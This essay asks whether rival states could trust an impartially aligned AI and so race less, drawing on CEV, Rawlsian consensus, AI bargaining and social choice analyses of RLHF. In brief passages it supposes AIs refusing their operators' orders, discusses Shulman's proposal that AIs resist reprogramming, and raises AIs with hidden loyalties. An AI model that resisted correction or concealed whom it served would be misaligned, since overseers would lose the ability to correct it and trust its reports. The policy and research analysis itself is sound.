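# Could Every Political Faction Trust an Aligned AI, and Would That Slow AI Races Between States?

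## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do a growing share of skilled human work, and politicians in both countries describe the contest as a race. Writers on AI policy use the word more narrowly, to mean a competition to build powerful AI first in which each side accepts more risk because it fears that the other will win. A company or state in such a race may cut short its safety tests or hand decisions to a system it does not fully understand, which also endangers people outside the race.

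Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Much of that work concerns the wishes of whoever runs the system, but some writers propose an AI whose goals give weight to the values of every faction, whoever built it. (A faction is any group with its own political aims and the means to resist, such as a party, a movement, a government or a bloc of states.) They argue that nobody would have a reason to fight over who builds such an AI, so states would stop racing or would forgo building their own.

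An alignment target is the set of goals, values or instructions that designers want an AI to follow. The argument that an aligned AI would slow races between states depends on three claims about such targets. Acceptability is the claim that there is at least one target that every faction would prefer to a race. Assurance is the claim that each faction could confirm that the AI has that target. Incentive is the claim that states would then race less or decide not to build the AI at all. Acceptability isn't enough without assurance, because even if philosophers agreed on a perfect target, a defence ministry would still have no way to check that a foreign AI had it.

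### Why being first might bring lasting dominance

Most technical leads fade because a rival can buy the product, take it apart, hire away some engineers and catch up within a few years. AI could be an exception, because AI can do research. Once a system can design its own successors, the better AI produces the next one sooner, and the gap widens while the rival is still copying the last version. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI might change economies and governments, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects technological and economic change to speed up enormously at that stage. He also thinks AI might by then be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, which now keeps even a much stronger state from imposing its will on a nuclear-armed one.

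The economic version of the worry comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI and national security. His *Want to win the AGI race?* raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would let an economy grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. A state that far ahead could outspend its rival on everything, and could make its dominance last by stopping anyone else from building a comparable AI. Writers on AI call such a position a decisive strategic advantage.

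A decisive advantage may never arise. If AI improves in small steps, and rivals stay a few months apart with nearly equal systems, then the first to reach any given level gains only a modest, temporary lead. But a government does not need to be sure that a decisive advantage is possible to act on the risk. A small chance of permanent subjection is enough to frighten its military leaders, and those of a rival state can reason the same way.

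All of this takes for granted that the AI does what its owner wants.

### Alignment with whom?

On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. He calls this intent alignment. The definition depends on the AI's motive rather than its skill. An assistant who buys apples, misjudging that their employer would prefer them to oranges, still counts as aligned because the assistant was trying to please the employer. A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with people's. Christiano's usual example is a system that tries to make paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

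*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the problem of getting a machine to try to do what you want into three steps. The person delegating a task has to work out her goal, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. Each step can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a developer named Ted wants a program that screens job applications without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program picks up much the same information from names, addresses and schools, and its hiring decisions are still biased. Ted can't solve the problem by checking every decision himself, because he built the program to save himself that work. Delegation is useful only if the agent has some freedom to act, but that freedom also makes a badly aligned agent dangerous.

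Ted failed to get what he wanted. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer named Mark sets out to build a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible, and he succeeds. The system also increases political polarisation, and when Mark finds out he changes nothing. Korinek and Balwit call Ted's case a failure of direct alignment, which concerns the operator's goals, and Mark's a failure of social alignment, which concerns society's goals and counts the welfare of everyone the system affects. They expect the two failures to need different remedies. Better engineering would have helped Ted, but it would not resolve the conflict between Mark's interests and other people's, for which they look to laws, norms and other forms of governance.

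The distinction needs adjusting for relations between states, because "society" can stop at a border. Korinek and Balwit mean to include everyone a system affects, but only as far as society considers their inclusion desirable, and a society may not want to include its enemies. An AI that served every citizen of one country with perfect fairness could still look like a weapon to a neighboring country. It is therefore safer to speak of operator alignment and impartial alignment. Operator alignment is alignment with the wishes of whoever controls the system. Impartial alignment is alignment with a target that gives weight to the values of all affected groups, including foreigners and opponents, regardless of who built the system.

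Two rival governments could each have an AI that obeys perfectly and never malfunctions, deceives its owner or pursues projects of its own. Both governments would then have solved alignment in Christiano's sense. If one ordered its AI to find a way to track the other's missile submarines, the AI would work on the task diligently and well. The other government would have no more reason to trust this AI than to trust the people who command it. That government might even have been safer when its rival's AI was unreliable and the rival hesitated to use it.

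If both machines instead had a goal that weighs the interests of both populations, an AI ordered to hunt submarines would count the harm to people on the other side and might refuse. The same techniques could instill either goal, so "solving alignment would calm the race" has no settled meaning until someone specifies which kind of alignment. Progress on operator alignment can strengthen the incentive to race because it makes a powerful AI more useful to the state that owns it. Impartial alignment can weaken that incentive, provided the rival knows about it.

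### Obedience as the goal, and the alternatives

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* for AIs that follow the words and the intent of their instructions and report truthfully on what they have done. He does not think they need an inherent love of humanity or must be incapable of carrying out a harmful instruction. He argues that the world can cope with some bad AIs as long as the great majority of computing power runs AIs that obey responsible actors, and people work to tilt the balance of technology towards defence.

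Barak lists a literal AI arms race among the dangers that remain after the technical problem is solved, so he is not claiming that obedience would end races. He also worries about governments with an endless supply of obedient agents. Such an agent would not have acted like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to treat a missile alarm as real. One of Barak's remedies is to make AIs in government put the constitution and other laws ahead of their instructions. That would give citizens some protection from their own rulers, but it would offer little to a foreign state, because a country's constitution rarely guarantees the safety of other countries. The phrase "responsible actors" is also of little help between rivals, since each government will take it to mean itself.

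Aschenbrenner goes further and treats operator alignment as a means of winning. He argues that because society cares about safety, the ability to align an AGI may well be the practical limit on deploying it, and that solving this problem could be the key to beating China.

Shulman has a similar worry to Barak's about obedient machines but draws a different conclusion. He says that once AIs make up most of an army and a police force, obedience stops being a safeguard, because whoever gives the orders needs no one else's consent. He wants such AIs to refuse illegal orders and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since otherwise someone could get around a refusal by rewriting the machine. He thinks their motives should reflect the interests and factions that need representing, and that a large supermajority should approve those motives. He is mainly discussing how to protect democracies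 from coups, but adds that authority over AI development should ideally reflect multiple countries too.

In its widest use, "aligned" means aligned to humanity as a whole. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It discusses whose values a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ought to have. It proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. It recommends including all living humans, partly because that is the obvious default on which people who disagree could settle, and argues that this proposal would not encourage anyone to race. Its case for restraint does not depend on CEV, however. It argues that the choice of goals is a distraction because nobody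 can at present give an AI any particular goals, and that states should halt development whether or not they ever agree on values.

### What each claim requires

For the target to be acceptable, the factions only have to prefer it to a race. How attractive a race looks to each faction depends on whether it expects to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values its own victory at 100 and both a rival's victory and a disaster at 0. Race modellers use "enmity" for how much worse a side considers a rival's safe AI than its own, and here it is at its maximum. The government puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and its own chance of winning, if there is no disaster, at 50 per cent. The race is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, to the government, and any shared target worth more than 40 is an improvement. If the same government is 90 per cent confident of winning, the race is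 worth 72. Two rivals can both be that confident, though they cannot both be right, and both would then reject a shared target worth 60 to each. Whether a faction accepts a target therefore depends on how it rates its chances of winning as well as on what it values.

Assurance is harder to provide than a public promise. Shulman gives the example of someone deciding how to regulate OpenAI who asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product, and is told to adopt a rule that happens to favour OpenAI. The advice may be sound, but how would the regulator know? Shulman says that parties using AI advisers must be able to verify the AI's honesty themselves or have people they trust do it. This need is greater for an AI that might run a rival's weapons. Each faction would have to rule out a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve one party while appearing to serve others. It would also want to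 know that nobody could change the AI's alignment target after the inspection.

Timing is also a problem, because states race before the powerful AI exists. At that point, a rival can examine only a development programme and its builders' stated intentions. Verification, which means checking what another party's AI or AI programme is doing, would have to begin at that stage to influence the race.

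The incentive claim is about how governments behave, and it could be false even if the other two claims are true. A state might accept the target and trust the inspectors but keep building for prestige or profit, or because it expects a third state to break the agreement.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

"States would stop racing" can describe quite different outcomes. In one, states still race, but less recklessly. Each still wants to be first but fears coming second less, so it spends another six months on tests. Shulman thinks such extra time could matter a great deal near the end, when the difference between two months and two years might decide whether developers manage to align the AI safely.

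In another scenario, states do not mind who builds AI first. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an extravagant picture of why they might not. People ask an AI for a personal utopia and get it, there are enough star systems for everybody, and nobody needs to fear that Mark Zuckerberg's AI would perpetuate racism because people can change their race or species at will. This scenario relies more on abundance than on fairness. Abundance would satisfy a faction that wants things for itself, but it would do less for one that wants its neighbours to live differently or wants a particular city. Even the first kind of faction would have to trust the builder to share.

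Indifference to who wins the race can also have a much bleaker source. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, argues that the winner's identity does not matter because nobody could control what they built, and everyone would die. On that view, winning benefits nobody. An obedient AI would give the benefits to its operator, while an impartial AI would produce benefits without giving its builder a special claim to them for being first.

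The remaining outcome is that nobody builds the AI. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes this for now, through an international ban, and argues that governments could agree to a ban while disagreeing about every question of value, because none of them wants to die. A ban differs from one state forgoing its own AI because it trusts another's, since somebody still builds in that case. If impartial alignment worked, it would lead more naturally to the shared machine than to a ban, because a government convinced that such an AI would treat it fairly would have a new reason to want one soon.

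## The philosophical argument for an AI that no group has reason to fight over

Rivals can't decide whether to trust a shared AI until it has a goal. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) and gave seven motives for it. Most concern safety or decency, such as protecting people now alive, leaving room for moral progress and stopping a few programmers from hijacking everyone's future. Another is to avoid giving people today a reason to fight over the AI's "initial dynamic", meaning the rules it starts with. If teams in Riyadh and Seattle would both build an AI with the same rules, neither has much reason to sabotage the other.

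### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The proposed AI would make the same kind of correction on much harder questions. It would also model what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve, he might say he is doing it because Steve hurts people, when his real motive is hatred. But if Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the killing is not part of his volition, because the man he hopes to become would be horrified by it. The AI would also model how people influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

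Such a forecast can go wrong in several ways. The person might struggle today to understand a wish they supposedly have (great "distance"), could end up wanting quite different things ("spread"), or might have wishes that contradict each other ("muddle").

The AI would look for agreement among humanity's wishes, but it would not decide by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Strong disagreement would weaken the case for acting, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, it would keep the options open. If humanity's wishes as a whole were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent.

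One reason to expect some agreement is that some disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and others on poor reasoning or on impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also thinks that hatreds cancel out while kindness adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This is a hope about human psychology, and he offers no data for it. He says that most people probably yearn to be better, but calls this intuition "worthless reasoning".

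### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Somebody is bound to call CEV unfair. Yudkowsky imagines Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on how to respond to Dennis, but Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Advisers therefore can't ask for the world for themselves, and a general rule of giving in to such claims would only help people like Dennis. So even a thoroughly selfish adviser will tell the programmers to ignore Dennis.

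This argument is harder to make to people who fight for a cause than to people who fight for themselves. Readers sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that they would get the engineering wrong and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as a careless academic might cover it with tiny smiling faces. He then supposes that they are brilliant, and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, but keep all of al-Qaeda's morals, in which case they would still destroy Israel and the United States.

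These programmers ask themselves what advice would keep an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were writing a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it commands, but he would never take that advice. He might accept only a more general method, one that could rescue people from errors they do not know they are making. The best way to persuade him would be to point out that he would want the programmers to follow the same method, so they have to follow it themselves.

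In Yudkowsky's telling, they would advise the unbeliever not to trust his present self and to work out what a wiser version of him would want. They cannot tell him to consult only Muslims, so they tell him to include the whole world. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they worry and ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to accept Islam. This advice more or less describes CEV.

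The programmers and the atheist both accept CEV because each side is sure it is right and expects wiser people to agree, so each expects the procedure to favor its own view. Confidence can therefore bring people with rival creeds to accept CEV. It has the opposite effect on rival governments, leading them to turn down a good compromise and race.

Yudkowsky limits this argument to projects that would prefer not to give anybody a motive to fight. He excludes those run by people like Dennis and those without the moral caution to doubt themselves. On whether even the remaining projects would have something to fight over, he writes, "I honestly don't know". He thinks they could probably agree that they did not know either and, as long as that remained true, agree not to care. He knew of at most one project with the caution he had in mind, so he had never seen two of them try to reach such an agreement.

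The argument depends heavily on this filter, since projects that would rather avoid a conflict are the least likely to start one. Governments might not pass it. Defence ministry officials can be careful and self-critical and still have a duty to put their own citizens first. They would neglect that duty if they let someone delete their country's name from their advice.

### A creed that might not survive

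Suppose the government from the earlier example, which valued a race at 40 and its own victory at 100, cares only about whether its creed prevails. Assume also, for simplicity, that CEV works without accidents. CEV is then worth 100 to the government if its creed survives extrapolation and 0 if it does not, so the government should accept CEV if it thinks the creed has more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving. It can therefore have serious doubts about its creed and still prefer CEV. But if it learns that the creed will not survive, it will go back to a race that might kill everyone.

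Yudkowsky comes close to conceding this when he discusses the Last Judge, a safeguard in which a tolerant, broad-minded person would look at the future CEV was about to produce and answer only yes or no. He worries that the judge might reject a good future out of shock. America in 2000 would have shocked Americans in 1800, and he thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If al-Qaeda's programmers used a Last Judge, he would advise them to set up a lot of safeguards. He does not want them to find out that "we'll all end up as atheists", and would rather they kept imagining the triumph of Islam and left the machine alone.

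The peace would then last only until the losers learned that they had lost. Real factions would make their own forecasts rather than wait for a Last Judge to tell them. A clergy that has watched its congregations shrink as schools improved, for example, may already think it has lost. Yudkowsky thought that speculation about what CEV would produce distracted people from the engineering. To discourage it on his own mailing list, he asked anyone who wanted to argue about the topic to donate to his institute at a rate of $10 for 48 hours, but no foreign ministry would follow such a rule.

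Some believers would reject the test whatever result they expected. A person who thinks that truth comes by revelation may not accept that knowing more and thinking faster leads to it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suspect that most people would dismiss such moral reflection, expect it to change little, or find their idealised selves undesirably alien. Others might accept only reflection that keeps their starting beliefs fixed, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. CEV can accommodate these people up to a point, because it is supposed to extrapolate each person's wishes in the way that person would want. But the more beliefs the AI exempts from revision, the fewer conflicts extrapolation can resolve.

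Forethought also suggests that people agree as much as they do today partly because they have reflected so little, and that their views may move far apart if they reflect much more. Much present agreement concerns goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Some agreement began as conformity, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

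These are good reasons to doubt that people would converge on the best possible future, the essay's subject, but peace requires much less agreement. Two factions with different utopias can both prefer an AI that cures diseases and prevents wars to a race that might kill them. The best defence of CEV relies on such modest goals. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave them to decide their own future. On the website If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares add that where people disagree about fundamentals, the AI should look for shared principles for handling the disagreement. An AI with such a limited role would threaten a creed less than one that redesigned society.

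For a minority, though, the protection is weak. Yudkowsky first favours objectors by making it easier to stop the AI than to steer it. But later in the same paper he says these rules should be in the initial dynamic only if they don't make that dynamic too hard to change. He fears that requiring near unanimity would preserve the programmers' early mistakes, and he wants a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the starting rules altogether. He admits that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. Yet he won't write in a bill of rights, because he thinks at least three of any ten rights he set down would be wrong, and that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. When a libertarian reader objects, Yudkowsky asks whether the reader would like some other minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him.

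Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) leaves small groups dependent on the goodwill of large ones. It also gives powerful countries a reason to refuse it, because nobody gets a larger vote than anyone else. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so an American government that expected to win an AI race might not want to give up its lead for that share of the vote.

People could also fight over the procedure itself. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, and he would let the programmers try about three definitions before he called it gerrymandering. Whoever chooses the definitions has some influence over the future, even if nobody can foresee its direction. Yudkowsky and Soares now think people could argue endlessly about such details, which is one reason If Anyone Builds It advises governments to set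 the question aside.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

If agreement depends on the factions not knowing the result, they should reach it early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related case in *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*. He argues that if projects in a close race collaborated instead, they could take more care, go more slowly and share ideas about safety. They would also do less damage by fighting one another and be more likely to spread the benefits widely. As a first step, he proposes a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A government that does not know whether it will be ahead or behind has reason to support the principle, because it might otherwise get nothing.

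Bostrom thinks people may find it easier than they expect to compromise over the proceeds, because extra wealth usually matters less to someone who already has a lot. A country with a secure claim to a tenth of an enormous fortune may not want to gamble it on getting the rest. But he notes that this effect could weaken if resources came to buy extra years of life instead of more entertainment than anyone has time for. Forethought argues that people may also want more than their rivals have, even if what they want is galaxy-sized works of art. States often care about their relative power in the same way, and two rivals can't both have the larger share, however much there is to divide.

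Timing is also a problem, because few governments think the subject important enough to negotiate about while nobody knows who will lead, and by the time they do, they can see who is ahead. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 28* expects everyone to favour the common good principle until somebody gains an advantage, and then expects the leader to keep that advantage to itself, and especially from its enemies. The participant proposes entangling the projects so early and thoroughly that no party could finish alone. The ideal time to do this has probably passed for politicians who already talk about winning a race.

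A shared goal would also leave some causes of racing in place. Two companies with the same ethical ideals would still compete for customers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose response to Bostrom appears in the guide, points out that firms get into arms races through this kind of ordinary market competition.

### Principles that leave beliefs alone

Another option is to design an AI around principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, without working out what anyone's beliefs would become. Gabriel (2020) looks for such principles in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people disagree about how to live and that evidence and argument are unlikely to end the disagreement. Even someone who had found the true morality could not convince everybody else of it. An AI that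 acted on it would impose one group's values on the others, and Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination if the technology were powerful.

Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus offers one way to find them. People agree on principles for a particular subject, each for their own reasons, and keep the rest of their beliefs. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Some people support these rights because they hold life sacred, some because they see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and some because rights have helped to prevent harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The al-Qaeda programmers could accept CEV only while they expected the world to eventually adopt Islam. A Muslim can support a right to protection from violence without expecting this, so nothing a Last Judge reported could undermine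 his support.

However, such a consensus covers less. Rights against harm have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions and give an AI little guidance on what to aim for. Rights to food, housing or health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also mainly concern how a state treats individuals, so Gabriel finds it unclear how they would guide a machine. They would give no clearer guidance on which of two countries should control a strait.

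Gabriel also considers the AI ethics codes published by companies, governments and other bodies. He cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues that compared 84 of them and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the codes differed over what these principles meant and who they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and few codes came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

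Even if governments agreed on a short list of rights and could trust every powerful AI to respect it, someone would still have to give the AI its orders on everything else. If the operator gave those orders, the loser of a race would at least keep its rights, and enmity would fall. But winning would remain attractive, because the winner would still decide whatever the list left open. A longer list would leave the winner less to decide, but fewer governments would sign it.

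In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems that shape a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. If each society made its own AI fair by its own standards, that might settle many disputes within a country, but two AIs that each serve a just society could still work against each other. Gabriel's 2020 paper quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene's phrase for the underlying problem, "the tragedy of common sense morality", in which decent people often come into conflict because they have different ideas of what is right.

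For cases in which people have not already agreed, Gabriel turns to Rawls's veil of ignorance. He asks what principles people would choose for AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed, and so could not tilt the choice in their own favour. Yudkowsky uses a weaker version of this veil when he deletes names from the advice he receives. The officers of a real general staff, however, know which side they are on and how many missiles they have. The thought experiment might persuade them that a proposed alignment target is fair, but they could still prefer to win.

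### A separate AI for each side

Forethought is more hopeful about trade than about agreement. It imagines superintelligent delegates bargaining for different groups, with plenty of time to look for deals and the ability to make "iron-clad contracts". Its essay is about how humanity might reach a very good future and does not discuss arms races, but the design would suit suspicious factions. Each could have an AI loyal to it, and no believer would have to accept an AI's judgment of what they would want if they were wiser.

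Such deals work best when the parties want different things. One group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable, familiar kind of utopia, while another that wants as much happiness as possible uses all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get nearly everything it values. Sometimes two groups can even share the same resources. For example, if one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they can create a society that has both.

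People who want similar things can have less to trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob. Two states that claim the same island are in Annie and Bob's position. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes another hard case, in which some people want the future to stay recognisably human while others hope for successors with radically different values. Both camps want to avoid a catastrophe, but they might disagree profoundly about what should follow if they succeed.

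Bargaining also encourages threats. If Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought notes that Bob is worse off for having met her even if she never carries out the threat. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such extortion. A state whose population or holy places were easy to harm would have particular reason to worry.

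Yudkowsky rejected a related design in which the AI would serve each individual's volition separately. The programmers would have to set the rules for how the separate wishes interact at the outset, and nobody could correct a bad choice later. He argues that a collective system could choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse. For rival states, those rules would include how much bargaining power each delegate started with.

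That starting position matters because, as Forethought notes, the outcome of any bargain depends on how power is distributed among the parties and on what would happen if they failed to agree. A state that could do well without a deal can demand more in one. If governments expected their AIs to negotiate for them, each would want to arrive with more computing power and a more capable delegate than its rival, and the obvious way to get them would be to race. Governments could try to prevent this by fixing everyone's share beforehand, but they would have to agree on the shares while each still hoped to be the stronger party.

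## What theorems say about combining the values of opposed groups

Governments that wanted to fix everyone's share in advance would need a rule for turning many conflicting wishes into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Its most famous result is an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

### Three policies and no winner

Suppose a public must choose one of three policies, A, B or C, for a shared AI. Forty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever policy the AI follows, a majority would prefer a different one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

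A points system avoids the circle. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their favourite and one to their second choice, so for every 100 voters B wins with 110 points, against 105 for A and 85 for C. But if C dropped out, A would beat B by 65 to 35, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore affect the result.

Voters can also change the result by lying. C's supporters like B least. If they falsely rank A first and C second, A wins with 130 points, which they prefer to a win for B. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that uses people's rankings to pick a winner from three or more options either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. A government reporting its people's values to an AI's designers would face the same temptation.

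Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. He required the collective ranking to agree with any unanimous preference, and its order for any two options to depend only on how people ranked those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that Arrow proved only dictatorships meet these conditions, meaning that one person's preferences settle the collective ranking whatever everyone else wants. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to AI training and concludes that a voting rule with Arrow's properties would give all the authority to one of the people providing feedback.

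This is a smaller problem for a shared AI than it seems. If a race is added as a fourth option and everybody ranks it last, majority voting still goes round in a circle among the three policies, but everyone prefers each of them to the race, which is all that acceptability requires. Arrow's conditions also leave out how strongly people feel and require a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. Majority voting would not go round in circles if the policies lay along a line and everyone preferred those nearer their own position.

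Even after the factions have ruled out the race, the cycle gives them something to fight over. If the AI follows A, 60 per cent of people would gain by replacing A with C, and if they succeed, 75 per cent will want B instead. Designers could stop this by making the first policy permanent, but then every faction would care a great deal about which policy was chosen.

### The vote inside the training

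Developers of language models already apply a voting rule, if only implicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behavior. The reward model gives each answer a single score even when people disagree about which answer is better.

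Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when people disagree, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The model assumes that a random person prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to fit the data. At the best fit, the average rate at which the model predicts an answer will beat the alternatives equals the actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the answers that win most often get the highest scores.

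In the example, B wins 55 per cent of its comparisons on average, A 52.5 per cent and C 42.5 per cent. RLHF would therefore push the AI towards B, even though 65 per cent of people prefer A to B. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, so real systems only approximate the Borda count.

Choices that look technical can change the voting rule. Many developers record which answer the majority preferred but discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A, B and C win one each, so B loses its lead and all three tie.

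Adding a reworded copy of B to the pool also changes the result. If people split evenly between the two versions, A's average rises to about 57 per cent and B's falls to about 53, so A wins. Language models produce near-copies all the time. Developers can give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but they then have to decide which answers are similar enough to count.

A reward model can even rank two answers in the opposite order to everyone's preference. To score answers that nobody has compared, it relies on a limited set of features, and the scores that best fit the data as a whole may put a particular pair in the wrong order. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with a simplified kind of reward model, but the proof does not show that it is common.

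*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot in the loss function", meaning that the formula training minimises also determines how people's preferences are combined. The result also depends on whose preferences are collected, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not yield society's preferences. A foreign government would first want to know who those contractors were, and then how their judgments were combined.

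### How much a group can lose

Comparisons between answers record which one people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much benefit users can lose as a result. It divides the highest average benefit that any AI could give its users by the average benefit from an AI trained with a given method. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and at 2 users might get only half the benefit they could have had.

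In the model, each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose the better answer more reliably when the difference in benefit is large. A number β sets how reliable they are. At β = 5, someone choosing between benefits of 1 and 0 picks the better answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but someone choosing between 0.1 and 0 does so only 62 per cent of the time.

Suppose a fifth of the population gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority votes almost unanimously for its answer and the majority is more divided, so every comparison comes out at about 50 to 50. The comparisons therefore can't show which answer is the minority's, even though its average benefit is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues use populations like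 this to prove that if each person makes a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 5 that limit is about 2.5.

RLHF can do worse than this. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum, when developers don't limit how far training moves the model. If they keep the model close to its original behavior, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

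The exponential case requires an unusual set-up. Nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that most people love but the model almost never gives, and the limit on training stops the model from learning to give it. That leaves two other answers, one that the majority values mildly and one that a tiny minority adores. People have compared these two almost only with the popular answer, and the minority's favorite can win those comparisons slightly more often than the mildly valued answer does. The model then gives the minority's favorite, which is worthless to nearly everyone.

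In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model tends to give. They prove that without the mismatch, a version of RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. So diversity among users is not enough by itself to make RLHF fail badly.

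Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without a limit on training. Two versions of the model compete to give the answer that more people prefer, and developers look for a strategy that no other strategy can beat on average. In a Condorcet cycle, this strategy is a lottery. For the three policies above, it picks A 50 per cent of the time, C 30 per cent and B, the Borda count winner, only 20 per cent. A lottery may suit a chatbot that answers millions of questions, but it would be a poor way to make a single, permanent decision about which of two countries controls a strait, because the loser would have little reason to accept the result.

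An AI can also have low distortion and still ruin a minority, because distortion measures an average over the whole population. Suppose an AI gives nine-tenths of people a benefit of 1 and gives nothing to the rest, who could be an entire country. If no alternative has a higher average, the AI's distortion is 1, the best possible score.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, deal with part of this problem by letting an AI answer different groups differently. Their method gives every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But coffee is an easy case because one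 person's cup does not affect anyone else's, whereas an AI cannot give two countries separate answers about who owns the strait.

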